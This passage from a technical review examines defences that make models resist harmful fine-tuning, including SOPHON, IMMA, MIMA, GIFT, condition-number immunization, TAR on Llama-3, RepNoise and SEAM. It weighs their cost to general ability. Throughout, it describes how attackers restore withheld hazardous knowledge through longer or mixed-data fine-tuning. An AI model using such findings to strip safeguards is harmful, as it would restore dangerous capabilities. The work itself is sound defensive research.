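The resistance also weakened under longer attacks. When the attacker trained for 50 epochs, the protected CAFormer reached 78.8% on CIFAR-10 with the Adadelta optimizer and 75.6% with Adam. Networks trained from scratch with the same optimizers reached about 64% in 20 epochs. Deng and colleagues estimated that the attack took about ten times as much effort as training from scratch. The simulated attacks also used Adam but lasted 50 updates, compared with about 12,500 for these attacks.

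The image generator's error on the original pictures rose from 0.478 to 0.500, which is sizable given how little errors vary in this experiment. Fine-tuning the unprotected generator on faces for 15 epochs lowered its error on faces from 0.477 to 0.445. The rise of 0.022 on the original pictures is about two-thirds the size of that 0.032 improvement.

The protected generator strongly resisted fine-tuning on faces. Its error was 0.990 before fine-tuning, close to the error of about 1 that comes from predicting no noise. After 20 epochs it was still 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

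### IMMA: a simulated attacker without rehearsal

IMMA, the earlier method for text-to-image generators, gives an idea of what happens when the objective contains no rehearsal. Its inner and outer loops form a problem with two levels. Let θ be the model's weights and *a* the parameters that the attacker trains, which may be some of the same weights or a small add-on. IMMA then solves

upper level: choose θ to maximise L(withheld concept; θ, *a**)

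lower level: choose *a* to minimise L(withheld concept; θ, *a*), which gives *a**

In practice, the simulated attacker takes one gradient step per round, starting from where it stopped in the previous round, so its progress accumulates.

IMMA has no rehearsal, but it restricts its upper-level updates to the cross-attention layers, through which the text prompt influences the picture. The simulated attacker seems to limit the damage too. When Zheng and Yeh removed it and only raised the loss on one concept, a wooden pot, the generator made poor pictures even after fine-tuning on an unrelated purse. This is probably because IMMA copies the simulated attacker's weights back into the model wherever the two overlap, and those weights come from steps that lower the generator's loss.

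Zheng and Yeh measured the effect on ten kinds of object in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They erased one object with ESD, an existing method that trains the model to stop drawing a named concept. They then tried to restore the object with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. They scored the pictures by how often an ImageNet classifier recognised the intended object.

Without IMMA, three epochs of LoRA raised recognition of the erased object from 1.3% to 45.5%. With IMMA, recognition of that object reached only 2.2%, but recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%. The loss varied widely with the withheld object. Protection against drawing garbage trucks cut recognition of the others from 63.8% to 25.5%, while protection against French horns cut it only from 64.9% to 57.6%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this loss as a limitation of the method. The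 figures also exclude any damage from the erasure itself, because the starting model had already been through ESD.

Zheng and Yeh are more positive about fine-tuning for other concepts, but their measure can hide a loss. They compare pictures from the protected and unprotected models after the same fine-tuning, once for the withheld concept and once for other concepts:

RSGR = (similarity for other concepts − similarity for the withheld concept) / similarity for other concepts

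If the similarity is 0.6 for the other concepts and 0.3 for the withheld one, the RSGR is 50%, even though protection has changed the other concepts considerably. Zheng and Yeh found positive values throughout and concluded that IMMA doesn't harm adaptation to other concepts. But a positive value shows only that the withheld concept changed more than the others.

### Holding other concepts in place

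A publisher will often want to withhold more than one concept, but repeating IMMA for each one makes the side effects worse. In *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging*, Zheng and Yeh (2024) ran it for cars, then castles, then guitars, and the pictures of other concepts drifted further from those of the unprotected model. Their method, MIMA, simulates a separate attack for each withheld concept and merges the resulting weights into one model. The upper level then raises the merged model's loss on all the concepts at once.

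The merging step contains something like a retain set. It searches for weights that reproduce each attack's result on its own concept but stay close to the pretrained weights on general prompts such as "artwork" or "object". This is weaker than SOPHON's reinforcement because it constrains the simulated attacker rather than the model the publisher will release. No term directly penalises the released model for drawing other objects badly.

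MIMA's test resembles IMMA's, but it withholds three objects at a time and uses UCE, an erasure method that can remove several concepts. The table also includes two extensions of IMMA. "Joint" pools pictures of all the withheld objects, and "Compose" changes only part of the cross-attention layers. Each cell gives recognition without protection and then with it. LoRA was applied only to the withheld objects.

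| Method | Erasure method | Withheld objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMMA | ESD | 45.5% → 2.2% | 70.6% → 49.3% |
| Joint | UCE | 39.0% → 15.6% | 81.7% → 83.9% |
| Compose | UCE | 39.0% → 17.6% | 81.7% → 78.7% |
| MIMA | UCE | 39.0% → 1.4% | 81.7% → 77.1% |

MIMA lost 4.6 points on other objects and IMMA lost 21.3, but these losses are hard to compare directly because the two methods started from differently erased models and withheld different numbers of objects. The comparison within the UCE rows is fairer. There, MIMA blocked relearning far better than Compose and lost only 1.6 points more on other objects, while Joint lost nothing on other objects but left the withheld ones easier to relearn. Zheng and Yeh ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

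*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly includes rehearsal in its method. One step trains Stable Diffusion v1.5 in the ordinary way on harmless pictures, using 500 generated pictures for each withheld object. The next step raises the loss on the withheld concept and pushes the network's internal responses to that concept towards random noise. The method doesn't simulate an attacker.

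Abdalla and colleagues argue that alternating the steps works better than adding the two losses together. Let *g*ᵣ be the gradient of the rehearsal loss, *g*ₚ and *H*ₚ the gradient and second-derivative matrix of the protective loss, and *r* and *s* the two learning rates. A rehearsal step followed by a protective step changes the weights ψ to approximately

ψ − *r* *g*ᵣ − *s* *g*ₚ + *r s* *H*ₚ*g*ᵣ

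Adding the losses would give only the terms in *g*ᵣ and *g*ₚ. The extra term arises because the protective gradient is computed at weights that the rehearsal step has already changed. It nudges the model towards weights where the two gradients point in more similar directions, so protection undoes less of the rehearsal. SOPHON's alternating loops produce a similar term. The term is small in any one round because it contains the product of two learning rates, but it can add up over many rounds.

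In tests on 26 objects, GIFT's scores on safe concepts stayed close to those of the unprotected generator, while IMMA's were much lower. Abdalla and colleagues measured these scores while fine-tuning the models on the safe concepts, so the scores are mainly evidence of how well the models can still be trained on safe material. The models' retention of those concepts before fine-tuning could be better or worse.

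GIFT's resistance was somewhat weaker than IMMA's. A model protected against Van Gogh's style produced only noise for about the first 600 steps of fine-tuning. It then began to reproduce individual training pictures, but still couldn't generate a cat in that style. Abdalla and colleagues warn that the model may get worse at safe concepts that look similar to the withheld one. A retain set of general pictures would be least likely to help with those concepts.

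They also tried rehearsal after protecting a model against explicit images, training it for 1,000 more steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains. This improved its pictures of safe concepts, as expected, but it also made the explicit content harder to relearn. They leave the reason to future work. If the effect holds more widely, extra rehearsal would not always weaken resistance.

### Longer attacks and newer models

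SOPHON's simulated attacks last 50 steps and IMMA's take one step per round, but real fine-tuning often runs for thousands of steps. Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026), in *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, argue that attackers overcome such defences by training for longer. Their method, CLAMP, tries to make harmful training contractive, so that, roughly, successive updates draw the weights towards a nearby point instead of moving them far enough to learn the task. As Li and colleagues note, the CLAMP paper reports success as a ratio between protected and unprotected models under attack, which doesn't measure retention.

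The evidence on rehearsal comes from small or older models. SOPHON's largest classifier had 54 million parameters and ten original classes, and its generator worked with 32 × 32 pixel images. IMMA, MIMA and GIFT all used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Researchers have since tested IMMA as a baseline on the full ImageNet, and TAR applies simulated attacks to Llama 3. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* reports that several pretrained networks kept their accuracy on the original task. Its method limits how far several steps of harmful training can lower the loss.

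Li and colleagues tested IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP in November 2026. Their image models were still Stable Diffusion v1.4 and ResNet-18, but they also tried CLAMP on three language models. They found that fairly simple changes to the attack substantially weakened the protection.

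## When can resistance come at no cost to the original task?

Rehearsal repairs the damage that protective updates keep causing to the original task. Zheng and colleagues looked for conditions under which the updates cause no such damage. They showed that, in a very simple model with one layer of linear features, a publisher can slow harmful training while the original task keeps its best possible performance and even becomes easier to train. This works only if the data for the original and harmful tasks differ in the right way, and the result holds less consistently in real image classifiers.

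### Why an uneven loss is slow to minimise

Gradient descent moves the weights downhill on the loss, in steps proportional to the slope. The loss usually curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, like a long, narrow valley. The steps have to be small enough to keep the weights from bouncing between the steep walls, so they make little progress along the flat valley floor.

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its largest singular value, σmax, is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its smallest, σmin, is the curvature in the flattest. The condition number is their ratio, κ = σmax/σmin.

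Zheng and colleagues start from a standard result about gradient descent with a fixed step size. Let w₀ be the starting weights, wₜ the weights after *t* steps and w* the best weights. If the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is a bowl with one lowest point and no flat directions, then

‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

When the condition number κ is 1, the bowl is perfectly round and a single step reaches the bottom. At κ = 4 the upper bound falls by 25% per step, and at κ = 16 by only about 6%. A publisher would therefore want a large condition number for the harmful task and a small one for the original task. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that a slowly falling upper bound doesn't prove that training is slow.

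### The Hessian of a linear probe

The theory covers an attacker who uses linear probing to train a new output layer w. The feature extractor is a square matrix θ that turns an input x into the features xᵀθ. With the inputs stacked as rows of a matrix X and the targets in Y, the attacker minimises the squared error ‖Xθw − Y‖². Apart from a factor of 2 that cancels in the condition number, the Hessian of this loss is

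θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

The matrix K describes how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The original task has its own matrix, K_P, and the harmful task has K_H. The publisher can't change either one, but does choose θ, which both tasks share. Write κ_P(θ) and κ_H(θ) for the two resulting condition numbers, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves the raw inputs as they are. In this notation, the three conditions that Zheng and colleagues set for an immunized model are:

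- **The harmful task is harder to train:** κ_H(θ) is much larger than κ_H(I).
- **The original task is no harder to train:** κ_P(θ) ≤ κ_P(I).
- **The original task keeps its performance:** the lowest loss that any output layer can reach on top of θ is about as low as with the best possible features.

The RIR combines the two conditions on training difficulty:

RIR = [κ_H(θ) / κ_H(I)] ÷ [κ_P(θ) / κ_P(I)]

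The targets Y don't appear in the Hessian, so to protect against country guessing, the publisher would need geotagged photographs but not the country labels. The absence of Y also limits what the method can do.

### An example with two features

Suppose that photographs have only two features, the shape of the main object and the colour of the landscape. ImageNet photographs vary mostly in shape, and the geotagged photographs vary mostly in colour:

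K_P = diag(4, 1) and K_H = diag(1, 4)

Here diag(4, 1) is the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The publisher doubles the colour feature by choosing θ = diag(1, 2). Because θ appears twice in θᵀKθ, doubling a feature quadruples its curvature.

| Task | Hessian on raw inputs | κ | Hessian with θ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ImageNet classes) | diag(4, 1) | 4 | diag(4, 4) | 1 |
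| Harmful (countries) | diag(1, 4) | 4 | diag(1, 16) | 16 |

The RIR is (16/4) ÷ (1/4) = 16. The output layer for ImageNet classes now trains in one step with a well-chosen step size. For the attacker, the weight on shape is the slowest to train. With the step size set to 1/σmax, its error used to shrink by a quarter per step and now shrinks by a sixteenth, so reducing it to a tenth of its starting value takes about 36 steps instead of 8.

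But the attacker still finds the right weight for colour in a single step. If landscape colour alone were enough to identify the country, θ wouldn't slow the attacker at all, despite the condition number of 16. A large κ means that some set of labels would be slow to learn on these photographs, but the attacker's labels may be quick to learn.

### How far apart the two tasks can move

If K_P and K_H are equal, the two Hessians are equal for every θ, and the RIR is always 1. For example, if both matrices are diag(4, 1), rescaling with diag(1, 2) lowers both condition numbers to 1, and rescaling with diag(2, 1) raises both to 16. Labels don't affect the Hessian, so any two tasks with the same inputs also have equal Hessians. Henderson and colleagues used one set of biographies for both the profession task and the gender task, so a θ chosen this way couldn't have given the two tasks different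 condition numbers.

Zheng and colleagues make a broader claim about singular vectors, the directions in which the data vary most, second most and so on. They write that if these directions match in order between the two tasks, no θ can maximise the harmful condition number and minimise the original one at the same time. This is too strong as a limit on protection. For example, the directions of K_P = diag(100, 1) and K_H = diag(4, 1) match, but θ = diag(1, 10) lowers the original task's condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful task's from 4 to 25. Their formula for the singular values of θᵀKθ also holds only in special cases, such as when θ stretches the data along the data's own directions, so it is safer to compute the matrix directly.

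The limit depends on how the two tasks' variation compares in each direction. For a direction v, let

r(v) = (vᵀK_H v) / (vᵀK_P v)

and let r_max and r_min be its largest and smallest values. For any change w in the output weights, the harmful task's curvature along w is r(θw) times the original task's. The harmful σmax is therefore at most r_max times the original one, and the harmful σmin is at least r_min times the original one, which gives

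κ_H(θ) ≤ (r_max / r_min) × κ_P(θ)

In the two-feature example, r is 1/4 for shape and 4 for colour. The harmful condition number can therefore be at most 16 times the original one, and θ = diag(1, 2) reaches that limit. This maximum factor gets closer to 1 as the two sets of photographs become more alike.

A publisher can raise the harmful task's condition number further by letting the original task's rise too. With θ = diag(1, 20), the harmful task's condition number is 1,600 and the original task's rises from 4 to 100, but the RIR is still 16. A high RIR therefore doesn't guarantee that the original task remained easy to train, so readers should look at the two ratios separately.

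### What an invertible θ preserves

If θ is invertible, another matrix, θ⁻¹, undoes it, so the features contain all the information in the raw inputs. Suppose w is the best output layer for the raw inputs. Then θ⁻¹w gives identical predictions from the features, because

xᵀθ(θ⁻¹w) = xᵀw

In the example, halving the weight on colour compensates for doubling that feature. The lowest achievable loss on the original task is therefore unchanged, so the publisher loses no performance on it after refitting the output layer.

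By the same algebra, the best harmful output layer also has an exact equivalent on the new features, so the attacker can still learn the harmful task just as well, only in more steps. Going from 8 steps to 36 is a small obstacle when each step trains only one layer. The attacker in this setting could also skip θ and train on the raw inputs, which is the linear version of starting from scratch. More generally, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) proves that an attacker who adapts to a defence that works by slowing convergence can bypass it efficiently.

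To block the harmful task permanently, θ would have to discard information. For example, θ = diag(1, 0) deletes the colour feature, and no linear probe can recover it. The original task then loses whatever colour contributed, which might be very little for telling dogs from trucks but a lot for telling lakeshores from deserts. In the linear setting, then, a publisher can delay the attacker without reducing performance on the original task, but a permanent obstacle does reduce it unless that task had no use for the deleted feature.

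### Training for a high ratio

To find a suitable θ, Zheng and colleagues add two regularisers, or penalty terms, to ordinary training. For a matrix with full rank and singular values σᵢ, these are

R_well = ½ × (σmax² − average of σᵢ²)

R_ill = 2 / (average of σᵢ² − σmin²)

R_well comes from earlier work on numerical stability. It is zero when all the singular values are equal, and it grows as the gap between the largest one and the rest widens. R_ill is new, and it approaches zero as the gap between the average and the smallest value widens. In the two-feature example, doubling the colour feature lowers R_well for the original task from 3.75 to 0 and R_ill for the harmful task from 0.27 to 0.016.

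With ω as the original task's output layer, training then minimises

λ_H × R_ill(harmful Hessian) + λ_P × R_well(original Hessian) + loss on the original data

where λ_H and λ_P are adjustable weights. Zheng and colleagues match the three terms to the three conditions in their definition. The loss on the original data is rehearsal, as in SOPHON. R_well adds something that rehearsal doesn't provide, because a model can perform well on a task and still be slow to retrain on it. Unlike SOPHON and IMMA, the method needs no simulated attacker, since the harmful Hessian stands in for the attacker's training run.

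Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough step on R_ill alone raises the harmful condition number, and that a small enough step on R_well alone lowers the original one. Both proofs require the relevant extreme singular value to be unique. They acknowledge that these guarantees may not hold when training uses all three terms at once. The balance then depends on λ_H and λ_P, which they set by matching gradient sizes and then trying a few multiples. They list only one final setting for each experiment, so their results, like SOPHON's, don't show how retention changes as resistance increases.

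### House prices and handwritten digits

The first experiments used linear features, as in the theory. One used data on house sales, with 79 features per house. The original task was to predict lot size, and the "harmful" task was to predict the sale price of houses in a different zoning category. Protection multiplied the harmful task's condition number by 19 and reduced the original task's by about 95%, for an RIR of 356. Zheng and colleagues then trained output layers, choosing the best step size at every step. With protection, the layer for sale prices converged more slowly than it did on the raw inputs, and the layer for lot sizes converged faster.

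The other linear experiment used MNIST's handwritten digits. Zheng and colleagues made ten two-class tasks from them and paired each task, as the harmful one, with each of the other nine, as the original one, for a total of 90 pairs. They counted a pair as protected if its RIR was well above 1. The table compares their full method with R_ill alone, an adaptation of IMMA, and direct optimisation of the two condition numbers.

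| Method | Change in harmful κ | Change in original κ | Average RIR | Pairs protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ill alone | × 14.8 | × 8.7 | 1.9 | 0 of 90 |
| IMMA | × 4.5 | × 2.8 | 1.8 | 1 of 90 |
| Direct optimisation of κ | × 3.2 | × 0.76 | 69.7 | 58 of 90 |
| Full method | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | 70.0 | 90 of 90 |

Using R_ill alone raised the harmful task's condition number the most, but it also made the original task much harder to train. Direct optimisation matched the full method's average RIR, but its results varied much more with the random starting weights, with a standard deviation of 54 compared with about 3 for the full method.

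An RIR of 70 overstates how much harder the harmful task became to train, because that task's condition number rose only about sixfold. The rest of the RIR comes from the original task becoming easier, which helps the publisher but does not slow an attacker. In these experiments, the evidence that the model retains its performance on the original task comes from the algebra rather than from measured accuracy.

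### ImageNet

The output layer of a deep network is still linear, so the same kind of Hessian describes linear probing on its features. But the guarantee about the best achievable loss no longer holds. ResNet18 reduces each photograph to 512 numbers and the ViT reduces it to 768, and no matrix can undo the nonlinear layers that produce them. Protective training can therefore destroy information that the original task needs, and the only way to tell whether it has is to measure accuracy on that task.

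Zheng and colleagues started from networks that already classified ImageNet photographs. In separate runs they withheld Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, and Country211, which contains users' photographs from 211 countries and is a real version of the country-guessing task. For deep networks, the RIR compares the protected network with the starting network instead of with the raw inputs.

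| Network | Withheld task | Change in harmful κ | Change in ImageNet κ | RIR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 3.5 | 68.24% → 62.36% |
| ResNet18 | Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 8.7 | 68.24% → 65.01% |
| ViT | Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 34.5 | 81.78% → 82.79% |
| ViT | Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 41.3 | 81.78% → 83.17% |

These condition numbers are rough estimates. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed them on 20 groups of 100 images and averaged the results. The features of 100 images can span at most 100 of the 512 or 768 possible directions, and the calculation ignores directions with no variation. The estimates therefore describe samples of 100 images, while an attacker would probably train on thousands.

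Zheng and colleagues also trained output layers to recognise cars. On both networks, the layer learned more slowly on features from their method than on those from the alternatives, though for ResNet18 the effect on the attacker may be modest. Li and colleagues, who withheld other tasks, found that protection lowered average accuracy after ordinary linear probing from 47.7% to 45.5% on types of food and from 75.2% to 71.2% on flowers. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* adds that protection based on condition numbers isn't guaranteed to persist during fine-tuning, and proposes a measure based on the outcome of fine-tuning instead.

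### Was the lost accuracy the price of protection?

In the four runs in the table, more resistance goes with a better change in accuracy. As the RIR rises from 3.5 to 8.7, 34.5 and 41.3, the change in accuracy goes from −5.9 points to −3.2, +1.0 and +1.4. If resistance had caused ResNet18's lower accuracy, the runs with more resistance should have lost more accuracy. The runs differ in too many ways to conclude that resistance improves accuracy, but they also don't show that it lowers accuracy by a fixed amount.

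Comparing methods on the same network is more informative. These are the results for ResNet18:

| Method | RIR (Cars) | ImageNet accuracy (Cars) | RIR (Country211) | ImageNet accuracy (Country211) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 1 | 68.24% | 1 | 68.24% |
| R_ill alone | 1.06 | 63.84% | 1.04 | 62.17% |
| IMMA | 0.97 | 63.57% | 0.97 | 67.03% |
| Direct optimisation of κ | 1.53 | 63.65% | 1.47 | 66.81% |
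| Full method | 3.47 | 62.36% | 8.71 | 65.01% |

With Cars withheld, every method lost between 4.4 and 5.9 points, whether or not it gave any protection. IMMA, which had an RIR below 1, ended only 1.2 points above the full method. With Country211 withheld, the gap was 2.0 points. If IMMA's loss is typical of what this kind of training does to ResNet18 without useful protection, protection itself accounts for only one or two points of the full method's loss.

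However, IMMA is a poor substitute for a matched control because its adversarial terms can do damage even when they fail to protect the model. With Country211 withheld, R_ill alone lost 6.1 points, more than any other method, yet its RIR was only 1.04.

The effect of extra training is clearer for the ViT. When Zheng and colleagues used R_ill alone against Cars, the ViT's ImageNet accuracy rose to 82.21%, even though R_ill contains no term for ImageNet. Making cars harder to learn is unlikely to improve ImageNet accuracy, so some training on ImageNet, perhaps only of the output layer, probably accompanied every method and caused at least part of the gain. The ViT still had room to improve on ImageNet, perhaps because it learned its features with CLIP, from pictures and captions, as its name in the software library they used indicates.

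Ordinary further training is a less likely cause of ResNet18's loss, because the runs lasted only three passes through the withheld dataset, with a learning rate of 0.00001. Another possible cause is batch normalisation, a step in ResNet18 that rescales features using running averages over recent training images. Thousands of car photographs could shift these averages away from the values that suit ImageNet, whichever method the publisher used. Country211's photographs are more varied, so they might shift the averages less, which would fit the smaller losses for three of the four methods. The ViT doesn't use batch normalisation, so it would not be affected in this way. Holding the averages fixed would be an easy way to test this conjecture.

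R_well may also have affected accuracy, since a better-conditioned task trains faster and the runs were short. On the ViT, direct optimisation and the full method were the only two methods that lowered ImageNet's condition number, and they also reached the highest accuracies whichever task was withheld. This pattern didn't hold on ResNet18, where the full method lowered ImageNet's condition number the most with Cars withheld but had the lowest accuracy.

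During protection, Zheng and colleagues updated the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet18 but only the final transformer block of the ViT. The ResNet18 blocks hold at least three-quarters of the weights that produce its features. A ViT of this size has twelve blocks, so the final one holds only about 8%. Changing fewer weights leaves more of the original network intact, which might explain why the ViT did better. Zheng and colleagues don't report runs that update different numbers of layers on the same network.

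The ViT has more features and many more weights than ResNet18, so it may have more room to separate the two tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested both architectures, but their comparison can't isolate the effect of architecture because the two sets of runs also differ in starting accuracy, earlier training data, share of weights updated, number of passes, and the settings of λ_H and λ_P.

Their experiments don't isolate any of these three explanations. A matched control on each network would measure the effect of further training, and varying the number of blocks updated in one network would show how much that number matters. Testing the effect of architecture would require two networks with similar earlier training and a similar share of weights updated.

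Zheng and colleagues also used the RIR and test accuracy to decide when to stop training. If they used the same test images for the reported accuracies, those figures are probably slightly too high. This wouldn't explain the difference between the two networks, because they used the same stopping rule for both.

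## What do protected language models lose?

Protective training can weaken one of a language model's abilities, such as answering questions, continuing text or holding conversations, while leaving another intact. A protected image classifier, by contrast, has one main score that can fall. A language model's full Hessian is also far too large to compute, so defences use simulated attacks, changes to internal activations, or rough substitutes for curvature. These defences try to preserve general ability in different ways, and two of the main ones include no ordinary rehearsal.

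### Simulated attacks on Llama 3

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) applies the nested loops of SOPHON and IMMA to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) used TAR mainly to withhold expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity.

The first of the two training phases, Random Mapping, removes the withheld knowledge. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model until its activations on hazardous text line up with those vectors, while also training it normally on harmless text.

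The second phase makes the removal hard to undo. In each of 750 rounds, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, checks the copy at several points, and updates the real model so that future copies do worse. TAR trains some copies on harmless text first, then on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues added this attack after it broke an earlier version of the defence. Including it lowered the model's post-attack accuracy on biosecurity questions, averaged over 28 test attacks, from 50.2% to 31.3%.

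The real model's updates minimise

λ_TR × L_TR(attacked copy, hazardous text) + λ_retain × L_retain(real model, harmless text)

TAR's tamper-resistance loss L_TR rewards high entropy in the attacked copy, meaning that the copy spreads its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. With this loss, the attacker's loss stayed high for the whole simulated run. When L_TR was the attacker's own loss with its sign reversed, the attacker's loss jumped in the first few steps of fine-tuning and then quickly fell again. SOPHON's equal-probability loss is similar to TAR's entropy loss, but applies to image classes.

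The retain loss has two parts:

L_retain = next-token loss on harmless text + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

Here h(x) is the model's internal activations on a harmless text x, and h₀(x) is those of an earlier copy. The first part is ordinary rehearsal. The second is stricter because the model must reach its predictions through roughly the same internal steps as before.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a four-option test where guessing scores 25%. They measured general ability with MMLU, leaving out subjects related to the withheld domain. The "after attack" column gives the average result across 24 to 26 fine-tuning attacks per domain, most of them 500 steps long.

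| Withheld domain | Unrelated MMLU subjects, before and after protection | WMDP, unprotected | WMDP, protected | WMDP, protected and then attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3% → 54.7% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 68.2% → 56.5% | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2% → 60.7% | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The average loss on MMLU was 10.6 points. The biosecurity model lost 30% of its margin above guessing, the chemical model 27% and the cybersecurity model 17%. *TamperBench* found a larger drop for a published TAR model on the harder MMLU-Pro.

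Removing hazardous knowledge doesn't have to lower accuracy on unrelated subjects this much. RMU, an existing method that scrambles activations on hazardous text without simulating an attack, lowered biosecurity accuracy to 31.2% and left accuracy on unrelated subjects at 65.8%. But the attacks restored biosecurity accuracy to 64.9%. On the same model and tests, TAR scored 11 points lower than RMU on unrelated subjects, and 30 points lower on hazardous questions after the attacks.

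TAR also has a version that protects refusals instead of removing knowledge. Its tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked copy for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The model's conversational quality dropped substantially, from 8.1 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, in which another language model grades conversations out of ten. After fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers succeeded slightly less often than on the ordinary model, 63.9% of the time compared with 72.5%.

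To test whether protected models can still learn harmless material, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on economics texts for 800 steps. Accuracy on two economics subjects rose from 56.7% to 64.2% for the biosecurity model and from 56.8% to 62.2% for the cybersecurity model, while WMDP accuracy rose by at most 1.2 points. They didn't give an unprotected model the same training, so part of the gain may come from recovering economics knowledge that the protection had suppressed.

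### How much each extra point of resistance costs

TAR's experiments cover more than one point on the trade-off, unlike SOPHON's. Tamirisa and colleagues varied λ_TR, the weight on tamper resistance, and removed parts of the method one at a time. These results are for biosecurity, and the full method's figures differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

| Version | Unrelated MMLU subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack |
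|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Full method, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5% | 29.3% | 40.8% |
| Full method, λ_TR = 4 | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| λ_TR = 4, no activation matching | 49.6% | 26.6% | 38.7% |
| No Random Mapping | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |

As resistance increased, each further point of it took away much more general accuracy. With λ_TR = 1, the model lost 4.8 points of general accuracy and the attackers' average result fell by 29.7 points. Raising λ_TR to 4 took another 7.6 points of general accuracy but lowered the attackers' result by only 9.5 more. A publisher willing to let attackers average 41% instead of 31% on the hazardous questions would therefore avoid about 60% of the loss in general accuracy. Two settings on one model can't show the whole trade-off, but they suggest that TAR's headline loss reflects a choice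 to push resistance far.

Removing the activation-matching term made the model worse at harmless subjects and easier to attack, so at this setting, preserving general ability more strongly didn't weaken the protection. GIFT's extra rehearsal had a similar effect on an image generator. The second phase can also repair some of the damage from the first, since the full method with λ_TR = 1 scored higher on harmless subjects than Random Mapping alone.

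### Removing information inside the model

RepNoise also scrambles activations. Rosati developed it with several people who also worked on the four conditions for a successful defence, and *Representation Noising* (2024) presents it as a defence for publishers who lose all control once an attacker has the weights. It is based on the idea that a model trained to refuse can still hold the information needed for a harmful answer. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuning for safety often adds only a thin "wrapper" around underlying abilities, so an attacker needs only to remove the wrapper.

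RepNoise pushes the activations for harmful text towards random directions in every layer of the network. This lowers the mutual information between the activations and the text, meaning that the activations reveal less about the text. Layers near the output can't use details that earlier layers no longer pass along, so the attacker's training has less information to use.

In the linear setting, a permanent obstacle had to discard information, so the original task lost any of that information it had been using. The same reasoning suggests that RepNoise's effect on a model's other abilities depends on how many features they share with the harmful text. If instructions for making a poison share most of their features with ordinary chemistry lessons, scrambling the features of one will damage the other unless training on retained data preserves the lessons. The loss could be small if the features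 are mostly separate. RepNoise also scrambles features only for the kind of text that the defender supplies, and *Representation Noising* limits its claim to attacks that use data from the same distribution.

Tamirisa and colleagues list MT-Bench scores of 6.2 for a RepNoise model and 6.3 for TAR. These scores are not evidence of similar losses, because the RepNoise model derives from Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model whose unprotected score they don't list.

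### Lost ability as the attacker's penalty

TAR and RepNoise are designed to keep harmful training from working. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduced SEAM, which lets the training proceed but makes it damage the model's general ability. Zloczower and colleagues describe this strategy as "self-destruction".

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful data and g_b the gradient on harmless data. If an attacker takes one small step with learning rate η, the harmless loss changes by about

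−η × ‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖ × cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. If both gradients have length 1 and η is 0.01, a harmful step at a cosine of 0.5 lowers the harmless loss by 0.005, so the attacker's model gets slightly better at ordinary tasks. At a cosine of −0.5, the same step raises the harmless loss by 0.005. SEAM trains the model to make this cosine as low as possible.

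A few harmful steps might do too little damage, so SEAM also raises the loss on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps. A logarithm dampens this term to keep it from ruining the model before release. A third term trains the model to answer harmful requests with refusals that GPT-4o wrote. The total is

L = L_unlearn + α × L_refuse + β × cos(g_a, g_b)

with α = 1 and β = 0.01 by default. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives, so SEAM estimates its gradient by comparing ordinary gradients at slightly shifted weights.

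The harmless data, 4,000 examples from a public set of instructions, affects only the cosine. No term rewards the model for answering those examples well. Wang and colleagues report that training on refusals preserved general ability better than training on the harmless examples. They suggest that the refusals counteract the unlearning term and stabilise the model's internal handling of harmful prompts. In their tests, protected models performed strongly before and after fine-tuning on legitimate tasks.

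SEAM is designed to make a model perform badly after harmful fine-tuning, so a low benchmark score at that point counts as resistance. Wang and colleagues found that weak attacks left the model mostly harmless, while attacks with high learning rates or a lot of harmful data made it collapse.

The penalty depends on the attacker using only harmful data. If the gradients of the harmful and harmless losses each have length 1 and their cosine is *c*, a small step against their sum with learning rate η lowers each loss by about η(1 + *c*). At *c* = −0.5, an attacker who mixes in harmless data can still improve on both. Only exactly opposite gradients would prevent this, and the cosine can change as training updates the weights. The penalty could also affect an innocent user whose data produced gradients similar to those of the harmful set.

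### Why BECON adds a plateau to curvature

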